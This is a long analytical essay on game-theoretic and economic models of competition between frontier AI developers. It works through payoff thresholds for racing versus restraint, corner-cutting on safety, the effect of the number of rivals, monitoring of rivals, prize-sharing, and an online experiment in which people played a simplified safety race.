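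Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state under mutual restraint, 1 for each in a mutual race, and 2 for a lone racer against 0 for the state it leaves behind. (This assumes their table lists the column player's payoff first. Read in the usual order, the numbers describe a harmony game.) A state with these payoffs should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to race, so inspections could be quite unreliable and still prevent a race.

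But in an example from the same paper, much less suspicion is enough to start a race. The United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%, and thinks China is 20% likely to build one if America doesn't. If it counts a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, it builds, and it would do so at any suspicion above 10%. So calling the race a stag hunt reveals little about how much trust restraint requires. That depends on the gaps between the payoffs, which nobody has measured.

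The comparison between losing and catastrophe is different for companies. A developer that comes second may lose its customers and perhaps go bankrupt, but its executives and shareholders survive, and many of them find other work, whereas they would not survive human extinction. In this respect, chicken describes companies better than it describes states. The exception would be a founder who believes the winner will control the world permanently and fears a particular rival enough to see defeat as a kind of extinction. Of the three dangers in *The Manhattan Trap*, loss of control applies most directly to a contest between companies, while a pre-emptive attack is a danger mainly between states.

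### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also model two states, but let one be ahead. Each state either pauses, which removes the danger from its own AI, or races, which leaves a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses can still win, though less often. The variable that matters most is C, the cost of losing control compared with a safe victory worth 1. Depending on C and on the size of the lead, the paper finds four "worlds":

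- In *Preemption*, both states race. This world includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- In *Trust*, both pause or both race, as in a stag hunt.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both pause.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and the outcome depends fairly predictably on capability. The paper's formulas then give Preemption for a C below about 1.6, Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. Doubling σ, the paper's measure of technological uncertainty, lowers these limits to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that is less sure a sprint will bring victory has less reason to take the risk. With σ at its original value, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 gives limits of about 0.8 and 5.9.

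A second racer does add some danger here, because it removes the chance that a careful state wins. Between level states in the first case, one racer brings a risk of about 12% and two bring 15%. That isn't enough for chicken. Working from the formulas, chicken between equals would require

s < e^(−B), where B = (1 − s) / σ

and s is the probability that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. In the cases that the paper plots, s is 0.85 and e^(−B) is 0.22 or 0.47. Even if the inequality held, C would have to be below −½, so losing control would have to be a gain. Chicken between equals never occurs in this model with a real cost.

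Subversion ends as chicken does, with one side racing and the other holding back, but the leader is always the one that holds back. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both sides follow the same policy, and C is 2. By the formulas, it then does better by pausing whatever the laggard does, even though its chance of winning falls to 62% if the laggard races. Racing raises the laggard's chance from 12% to 38% and exposes everybody to a catastrophe risk of nearly 6%. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms also waits while the laggard catches up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are probably too close together for this game to describe their rivalry. It might describe a developer several months behind, such as Moonshot, if the American leaders slowed down.

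Chicken is the less common formal model of an AI race. The models here mostly yield prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts, and most of the argument is over which of those two applies. Chicken would be the right model if a lone racer were fairly safe, a second racer more than doubled the danger, and losing were clearly better than catastrophe. The second condition is the doubtful one. A second developer adds little danger if nobody knows how to align a superhuman system, because one developer is enough to cause the disaster. But if developers know how and need several months to align each new model, a close rival could add much more danger by depriving them of that time.

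### The case for racing

Some people accept that AI is dangerous and still think racing is right. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He thinks a treaty would be unstable because any party could break out of it and reach superintelligence before the others could respond. The post also quotes Hunter Ash, who contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. A country can build bombs without firing them, so deterrence has time to work. On the view Ash is answering, building AGI is the same act as using it, and a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with.

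*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds three reasons a supporter of racing might give. AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so sooner is better. Alignment research may need powerful models, both to study and to use as researchers, in which case waiting would also slow safety work. And if AI begins to speed up its own development, a small lead could grow very large. Under the two tests, each argument, if correct, means that winning is worth more or that racing adds less danger, and either makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

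Low estimates of the risk have the same effect. A developer that puts the risk at 1% has reason to race alone unless it considers a catastrophe more than ninety-nine times as bad as victory is good. Ash thinks that only a probability of doom far above 50% would change the calculation. That would be right if a catastrophe were about as bad as victory is good. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that some people might see it that way because getting superintelligence quickly could determine whether they die of old age or live more or less forever. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good should stop racing alone when the risk reaches about 9%.

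How bad losing would be matters less to the case than its supporters think. It doesn't affect the threshold, because a developer that holds back alongside a cautious rival doesn't lose, but it does raise the amount of trust required. If the harm from losing were 50 instead of 10 in the stag hunt above, a developer would need to be 80% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, up from 57%. Aschenbrenner's worry about a secret breakout is therefore most persuasive as an argument that nobody could check whether others were keeping an agreement.

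Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, has argued against the arms race model for years. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) compares three games in which building costs 1 unit and whoever builds more takes 10 from the other. In the arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. In the "suicide race", any building destroys the 10 units that each player owns, so nobody should build. In the third game, building destroys everything half the time. A lone builder expects −1, a player who holds back against a builder expects −10, and two builders expect −6 each. This is a stag hunt, because each player does best by doing what the other does. With the same payoffs, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the risk of doom is below 45%, and harmony, where holding back is always best, if the risk is above 90%. These thresholds are high because the players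 lose no more in an apocalypse than in a defeat. Grace warns that the numbers are invented.

Grace also models a developer whose rival is certain to race. In one model, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, the rival spends nothing on safety, and half the value of the developer's own safety work carries over to the rival. Putting everything into safety cuts the developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. It is still the best choice in the model, because making the rival safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Yielding could also be better than racing back in the standing example, where two racers bring a 15% risk, if the remaining racer's risk fell below about 5.6%. That racer could lower the risk by taking more care, or the yielding developer could help by sharing its safety research, provided the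 rival used it. Grace treats her result as evidence that the answer is sensitive to the assumptions, which seems the right weight to give it.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Cities may compete to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, so the competition doesn't prove that a horse is worth having. The image helps counter the argument that AI must be a race because companies are racing. But it leaves out the shared hazard that soldiers from one city's horse could march on the next. Her 2023 article for Time illustrates that hazard better with a crowd on thin ice and riches on the far shore, where one person sprints because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob.

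Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing, then change its payoffs to reflect one argument after another. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| Argument | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A mutual race is more dangerous than racers admit | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
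| The winner may not be able to dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation and deterrence make restraint safer | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

On danger, they point out that testing a model is of little use if the developer can't stop when the results are bad. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it. They doubt that a leader could get far enough ahead to dominate, since rivals can steal its models, learn from their outputs or sabotage its data centres.

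The last step is the most open to question because it raises the value of mutual restraint partly on the basis of the benefits of cooperation. The stag hunt therefore depends on some of the cooperation it is supposed to make possible. In the third row, racing is still better than holding back if the rival races, and no worse if the rival holds back. A footnote sets aside the possibility that extinction is substantially worse than a rival's victory. Including that possibility and putting P below S would have turned the second row into chicken.

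They take no position on whether an actor should race if its opponent is certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because no actor is bound to race and because racing makes an opponent more likely to join in. In 2025 they could add that states were not yet racing towards AGI, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and many leading models were open for anyone to use. This reply is less useful to developers at the end of 2026, whose rivals are already releasing models every few months. Each company has to judge whether its own restraint would change anything.

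### What the four cells leave out

Giving the race a single label assumes that both developers see the same payoffs. Suppose A puts the risk at 2% and B puts it at 15%, and both think it is the same whether one developer races or both do. A is in a prisoner's dilemma and races. B is in a stag hunt and would hold back if its rival did, but it expects A to race, so it races too. One optimistic developer is therefore enough to start a race that the other considers disastrous. If B instead thinks that most of the danger comes from a second developer joining the race, as in chicken, it holds back.

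Public estimates don't settle which of these games the companies are in. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of AI takeover at 10% or more, Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Hassabis has called it probably "non-negligible". Ten percent is just above the 9% threshold in the running example, but these estimates cover the danger from AI as a whole, and which game the companies are in depends on how much danger racing adds. If even mutual restraint carried a 5% risk, a company would still gain by racing alone until the total risk reached 13.6%.

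Unequal developers can be in different games even when they agree about the risk. Suppose the risk is 2% throughout, but A would win a mutual race 80% of the time. A then expects 3.9 from a mutual race and 0 from mutual restraint, so for A the game is deadlock. B expects −7.9 from the race and is still in a prisoner's dilemma. B would welcome a pact to slow down, but A would refuse it until the risk reached about 5.7%. Grace observes in Time that researchers and investors may care a great deal whether Meta beats Microsoft, but most people have little reason to. A risk that is worth taking for a company can therefore be terrible for everyone else.

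The order of moves matters in a stag hunt, as it does in chicken. If one developer visibly holds back first and can't quietly resume racing, its rival does best by holding back too, and both get their best result. However, a paused developer can restart within days. Moving first doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because the second mover races whatever the first does.

Limiting each state to two moves is also crude. Roussel and colleagues suggest a third, in which a state continues development but spends more on safety, and expect it to be the best choice under some narrow set of conditions. They also note that a loser might still build its own superintelligence, so the danger may continue after the race. Abraham and colleagues raise the possibility that rushing causes minor accidents, which provoke a public backlash that stalls development. In that case, racing could reduce a developer's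 chance of coming first.

Each player is also made up of people with different payoffs. Roussel and colleagues point out that a government facing re-election may prefer a short-term gain that is bad for the country. A company has investors who want growth, a board with legal duties, and staff who may resign over safety. Treating the company as one player hides the possibility that one of these groups could change what the company does. Grace makes a related complaint about people who ask what "we" should do and mean only their own side. If the United States would slow down but for China, she argues, then China is very well placed to reduce the danger, since it could propose a mutual slowdown and expect America to agree. Similarly, when Amodei and Hassabis each say that they can't slow down alone, they are also telling their competitors that an offer to slow down together might succeed.

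## How rivalry divides effort between speed and safety

Racing and holding back are the two ends of a range. A developer decides how many weeks to spend testing a model, how many researchers to put on alignment and how much computing power to keep for safety work. Several models therefore let each developer choose how to divide its effort between speed and safety, instead of giving it only two moves. These models can show how far competition shifts effort toward speed, and what would shift it back.

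### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

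Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. With n teams, gain and loss balance at

s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra teams lower s because each one is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. A high µ raises s, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping. When µ is close to zero, the teams take no precautions at all.

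Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which all capabilities are public. With µ at 1.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
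| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk here. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' positions, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to compensate by taking risks. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own position or everyone's depends on the level of enmity.

When everything is public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to set its own safety Δ lower than the leader's, for a payoff of s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/e before overtaking becomes worthwhile for the second team. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster 80% of the time. A lead of 0.6 would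 halve that to 40%.

More teams mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Enmity can also be used to compare this model with the earlier games. It is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster. In the running example, it is 20/110, or about 0.18. If the disaster were twice as bad, enmity would fall to just under 0.1 and the teams would take fewer risks, as players do in chicken when the disaster is worse.

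### More firms sharing the same resources

In *Racing to the Precipice*, safety reduces a team's lead but uses up no budget. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that resources are limited. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. If more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, a larger part of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

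Intuitively, a firm gains more from speed when its rivals have a larger combined chance of winning. A lone developer will win the prize however slowly it works. If two equal firms compete, each can raise its chance of winning by at most one-half, and if five compete, by at most four-fifths. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this, because any increase in one firm's chance comes at its rivals' expense.

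Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does so only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms shift so much effort from safety to speed that the expected value is negative, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained why in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

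The stag hunt in the running example works the same way, because a developer wouldn't race alone but is better off racing if its rival races.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can improve safety because developers spend part of them on it. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in such an industry, although it would help in one with many firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A regulator would benefit from knowing whether the present handful of frontier developers is above or below the critical number, but that depends on how much their spending improves safety, which nobody has measured well.

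The model is relevant to whether executives who call for regulation while investing billions are sincere. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm may want constraints that apply to every firm for selfish reasons, because they relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety. A firm above the critical number would have especially good reason to ask for them.

### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, divides the incentive to hurry into parts and quantifies each. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge accumulates over time,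 so a slower developer reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the future earnings of all three.

The value of a month is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, meaning the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A racing developer accepts the delay only if this value reaches a hurdle:

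hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan assumes three developers (N = 3) and a monthly discount rate, r, of 0.25%, meaning that money loses that much of its value to a developer for each month it is delayed. The contested prize, π, is set at half of everything the industry stands to earn. κ measures how much finishing early improves a developer's odds of winning that prize. Gan sets κ at 0.075, which gives a developer that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three finish together.

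The formula comes from comparing what a developer gains and loses by finishing a month sooner. It gains r from earlier payment and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds. It counts only 1/N of the hazard that its own speed adds, since the rest falls on its rivals. Multiplying both sides of the comparison by N gives the hurdle, which has three parts:

- 0.25% a month for discounting, which would apply even without rivals
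- 0.50% because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and so demands three times the reduction
- 7.5% for the contest over the prize

Together, the parts total about 8.3%. If a common rule sets the same research share for every developer, only the first part remains. The developers all arrive together, so none loses its place by delaying, and the industry bears all of the hazard.

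| Situation | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest remains, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The numbers again describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and chose κ to make that an equilibrium. The 7.5% is therefore the remainder needed to produce that equilibrium after the other two parts supplied 0.75%, not a measurement of how fiercely OpenAI and Anthropic compete.

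The share of the danger due to the contest depends on whether you first remove the contest or make each developer count all the hazard it adds. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Making developers count all the hazard first cuts the risk to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard it creates gives three times the weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% when removed first, 20% when removed second and 44% on average.

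The common rule in the table is also extreme, leaving almost no computing power for capability research and stretching the period to nearly six years. The best rule that delays completion by at most 12 months would leave a 47% risk.

Adding developers raises the hurdle from 5.0% a month with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The risk rises from 53% to 75% and then to 81% with four developers, when research reaches its upper limit of 95% of computing power. This calculation assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each newcomer instead adds a fixed hazard, developers may do less research as the field grows, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

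Extra safety work reduces risk less than it might seem to. If every developer had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing developers would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving none to serve customers. The risk would fall only to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same 25% safety share, it would be 4.1%, as given earlier. The 6% in the table assumes the usual 5% safety share. Restraint by one developer also reduces risk much less than a rule for all.

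In the model, publishing every research finding immediately would slow developers as much as the common rule would. No developer could get ahead, and each one's research would move all of them closer to the danger at the same time, so each would take into account all the risk its work added. Real open-source releases come late and leave out private research. They also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

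### When a worse catastrophe deters nobody

In Gan's model, developers move more slowly when the technology is more hazardous, because each month of delay prevents more harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a race in which the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. Two players, mainly states but possibly companies, decide whether to deploy AGI first. If the AGI is aligned, the first to deploy takes everything. If it isn't, both suffer the same loss, no matter which one deployed it.

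Let a be the probability of alignment, V the value of the prize, D the loss from a catastrophe and I the cost of the investment. The payoffs are

- deploying first: aV − (1 − a)D − I
- following: −(1 − a)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better than following whenever aV is greater than I, however large D is. With a at 85%, D at 100 and I at 1, a player deploys if the prize is worth more than about 1.2, but the expected payoff from deploying is positive only if the prize exceeds 18.8. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". With a prize of 10, the first player deploys because it expects to lose 7.5 by doing so but 15 by following. Doubling the severity of the catastrophe would leave the lower limit at 1.2 and raise the upper limit to 36.5, making the region about twice as wide.

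In chicken, a worse crash does deter drivers, as the worked example showed, because swerving makes the crash less likely. Tan makes the same contrast with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war makes a first strike less attractive.

The cancellation depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the rival is about to deploy. If the rival would also hold back, then holding back prevents the catastrophe, and its full harm counts against deploying. This is why Abraham and colleagues found that a large enough danger could make restraint stable. Tan explains the difference by noting that their players choose before the race has begun, while his are already in it. The second assumption is that the rival's system would be equally dangerous. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment rises with research time, so if one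 player's pause led the other to test for longer, the other's system would be less dangerous and D would matter again. Tan's result holds for the last moments of a race, but it seems a mistake to apply it to the years before.

Even in those last moments, developers are slightly less willing to deploy if catastrophe is more likely, but not if it would be more severe. If the chance of alignment were 50% instead of 85%, the prize would have to be worth 2 to justify deploying, because the winner would be less likely to collect it.

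If a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, a worse catastrophe makes it hurry more. Tan calls the extra benefit it expects from deploying first the "saviour premium". This equals the severity of the catastrophe, D, times the difference between the two systems' probabilities of being aligned. A developer that rates its own chance at 90% and its rival's at 85% gains 5 points if D is 100, and 10 if D is 200. Tan gives Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of leaders who have justified racing in roughly these terms, though they can't all be right about who is the safest.

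Sharing the prize is more practical than penalizing deployment. A penalty that only the deploying player pays would not cancel out, but it would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to make that player's choice match what is best for both players together. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody could post a deposit that large. Giving the follower a share of the prize would weaken the incentive to be first, and an equal split would remove it. In the example, a 48% share would be enough to make the players wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together.

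### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

Tan's players make one decision about deployment. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance at a steady speed and can react to each other, but a firm that stops cannot restart. Disaster can occur only while the more advanced firm is still moving. A firm gains by continuing as long as the proportional growth in its profit exceeds the hazard. If the firms can see each other perfectly, both stop by the point where that growth equals the hazard. Either firm can stop there knowing that the other will see it and, with no reason to go on alone, stop as well.

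In the formulas, rivalry moves this point. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress raises the value of its prize at a rate of 0.3, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If progress had no effect on market share, the firms would stop after 1.0 units of time. When a lead wins market share (with a sensitivity of 1), the leader stops between 1.9 and 3.5. Doubling the initial hazard lowers the upper limit to 1.7. Greater danger therefore shortens the race, in contrast to Tan's result.

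This restraint can fail if firms are slow to notice when a rival stops. A firm that stops falls behind, and it remains exposed to the hazard until its rival notices and stops too. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain eventually. With faster detection, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, but each firm would prefer to stop second, so they still tend to go somewhat too far.

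Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other will keep racing no matter what. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At levels in between, the firms may stop at once or never, and faster detection can do harm at first because it makes waiting for proof that the rival has stopped a better choice than stopping first. The equilibrium in which both stop early returns only when detection becomes faster still.

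In the pacing model described earlier, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down and speed up again. The paper calculates how much secrecy is compatible with pacing. If new capabilities stay hidden for a time L before deployment, a firm that abandons pacing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If g is one half, six months of secrecy allow a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress.

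In the earlier example, g was one half and α − β was 0.1 a year, so pacing was impossible if the effective hazard was below 5% a year. If α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, is 0.2, pacing can survive any delay once the effective hazard reaches (1 − g)α, or 10% a year. Between these limits, whether pacing can survive depends on the length of the delay. With a constant hazard of 6% and a discount rate of 15%, it can survive up to about two years of secrecy. At a hazard of 5.5%, it can survive about one. If profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, these periods would be a tenth as long. Two years would become about eleven weeks, and a frontier developer could easily keep a model private for that long.

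Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators such as METR in the companies to report on models before deployment. This would make it harder to break away in secret but wouldn't force anyone to slow down. In the version with hidden capabilities, joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay.

### Where the models conflict

The models differ most on whether it helps to know more about rivals. This knowledge makes outcomes worse in *Racing to the Precipice* and mostly better in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, so they can use what they know only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival stop and respond by stopping too. A public ranking of capabilities tells developers where their rivals stand, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, while a check that a competitor has slowed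 down gives them the kind of knowledge Fudenberg and Koh's firms use. An evaluator inside a company could report whether the company was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how far ahead it was, although the two would be hard to separate completely.

Tan expects monitoring rivals' progress to help at first and then do harm. A developer that knows its rival is years from AGI can take its time, but one that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. This argument depends on the loser getting almost nothing, which is more plausible for AGI than for another commercial model.

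The models also differ on what happens when a new developer arrives. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the newcomer takes a share of existing resources, while in Gan's it brings its own computing power. In the earlier game of chicken with three developers, overall risk fell slightly because each developer was more reluctant to race. In practice, new frontier developers do some of both, since they raise new money and hire researchers away from rivals.

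No one has tested any of these models against the behaviour of actual developers, so their numbers are best read as illustrations of how each mechanism works. A dash in the table means the model's main results don't cover that question.

| Model | More rivals | Closer rivals | More information | Greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually more risk | More risk, because the leader has less room for safety | More risk than if no team knows anything | Less risk-taking |
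| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More speed and more risk | — | — | Firms may race even for a prize of negative value |
| Gan | More total risk in the cases calculated | — | Publishing all findings slows developers to the common-rule pace | Slower research, because delay prevents more harm |
| Tan | The catastrophe still cancels out | A sprint to deploy first | Calm early on, then a sprint | A larger loss deters nobody |
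| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | The same upper limit on the race | A level rival can strengthen the reason to go on | Usually an earlier stop, but can backfire when trust is middling | An earlier stop |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | — | Level firms can pace each other, and a leader may wait | Pacing is easier to sustain | Pacing is easier to sustain |
| What the conflict turns on | Whether a newcomer brings new resources and new danger | Whether level rivals can respond to each other's restraint | Whether developers can act on what they learn | Whether yielding makes a catastrophe less likely |

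## Experiments with people and AI models playing as racing developers

Researchers have had volunteers and language models play a simplified version of the race between frontier developers. The rules come from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In each round, two players choose between safe and unsafe development and split a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speeds. A safe player gives up 1 and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe player gives up nothing and moves at speed 1.5. Whoever finishes first takes a large prize. An unsafe player may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance is p for a player that is unsafe in every round, and proportionally less for one unsafe only some of the time.

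Han and colleagues don't assume that players calculate their best move. In their model, players copy whichever strategies are earning the most, and the question is which strategy takes over. The candidates are always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe, which starts safe and then copies the opponent's last move. (Later models in the same family add pledges and penalties.)

In a short race, the prize is worth far more than anything the players earn along the way. Two unsafe players reach it 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so both would be better off playing safe once the risk p exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. Unsafe play keeps spreading well beyond that point. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half of it against an unsafe one. A safe player gets half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. Averaged over both kinds of opponent, the unsafe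 player gets three times as much, 1.5 times as fast. Safe play therefore wins out only if the unsafe player survives less than 1/4.5 of the time, which means a risk above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all played safe, but nearly everyone ends up unsafe. With five teams, the upper limit rises to 94%, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones.

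In a long race, the earnings from each round matter more than the prize, and reciprocity can succeed. A conditionally safe player loses ground to an unsafe one only in the first round, and two conditionally safe players stay safe throughout. If nobody detects and punishes unsafe play, the formulas imply that conditional safety beats constant unsafe play once the risk exceeds 25%, whereas unconditional safety needs a risk above 64%. The 25% figure is too low, because the formulas omit the risk of setbacks for a conditionally safe player that has switched to unsafe play. Including that risk would raise the threshold to 50%, which is also the point at which two safe players start to earn more than two unsafe ones.

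### People in a race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned this model into an online game. They recruited 471 people through the research platform Prolific, and the main analysis included 338 of them. Each played a company racing against one anonymous rival, and could see both sides' last moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. Participants received £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5.

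A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Each round also paid a small sum:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. After the race, only winners risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

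A single round of this game is a deadlock, not chicken. Unsafe play pays more whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones. The whole race is different because of the setback. Two players who are always safe expect half the prize plus nine rounds at 1 unit, or 59. Two who are always unsafe expect half the prize plus nine rounds at 2 units, and keep it with probability 1 − p, which gives 68(1 − p). The two are equal at a risk of about 13%. A player who is always unsafe against an always-safe rival expects 121.6(1 − p), and the rival gets 5.4. If each player had to stick to one move for the whole race, the three groups would therefore have played these games:

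| Cap on risk | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Stag hunt |

A cap between 13% and 51% would have produced a prisoner's dilemma, but no group had a cap in that range. No cap produces chicken, because racing alone is worthwhile only below about 51% and yielding to a racer is worthwhile only above 92%. These thresholds don't overlap because a setback leaves a player with nothing and a defeat leaves it with 5.4, so losing is almost as bad as a setback. An experimenter can't easily widen the gap between those outcomes without first giving people money to lose.

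The size of the risk made little difference. From the second round on, people chose unsafe 64% of the time with a 10% cap and 56% with either of the higher caps. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered the comparison between 60% and 90% in advance, and they found no difference. They added the 10% group later, and 69% of its players were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in regressions controlling for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. A separate gambling task, meant to measure each person's appetite for risk, didn't predict their choices in the race either.

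The lack of any difference between the 60% and 90% caps is hard to explain if people were calculating carefully. With a 60% cap, a player choosing one move for the whole race should play safe only if they are at least 68% sure that their rival will too. With a 90% cap, they need to be only 3% sure. Some unsafe play still makes sense at the 90% cap, because a player who makes one unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize against a rival who always plays safe, at a 10% risk of a setback. But people at that cap played unsafe in more than half of their moves.

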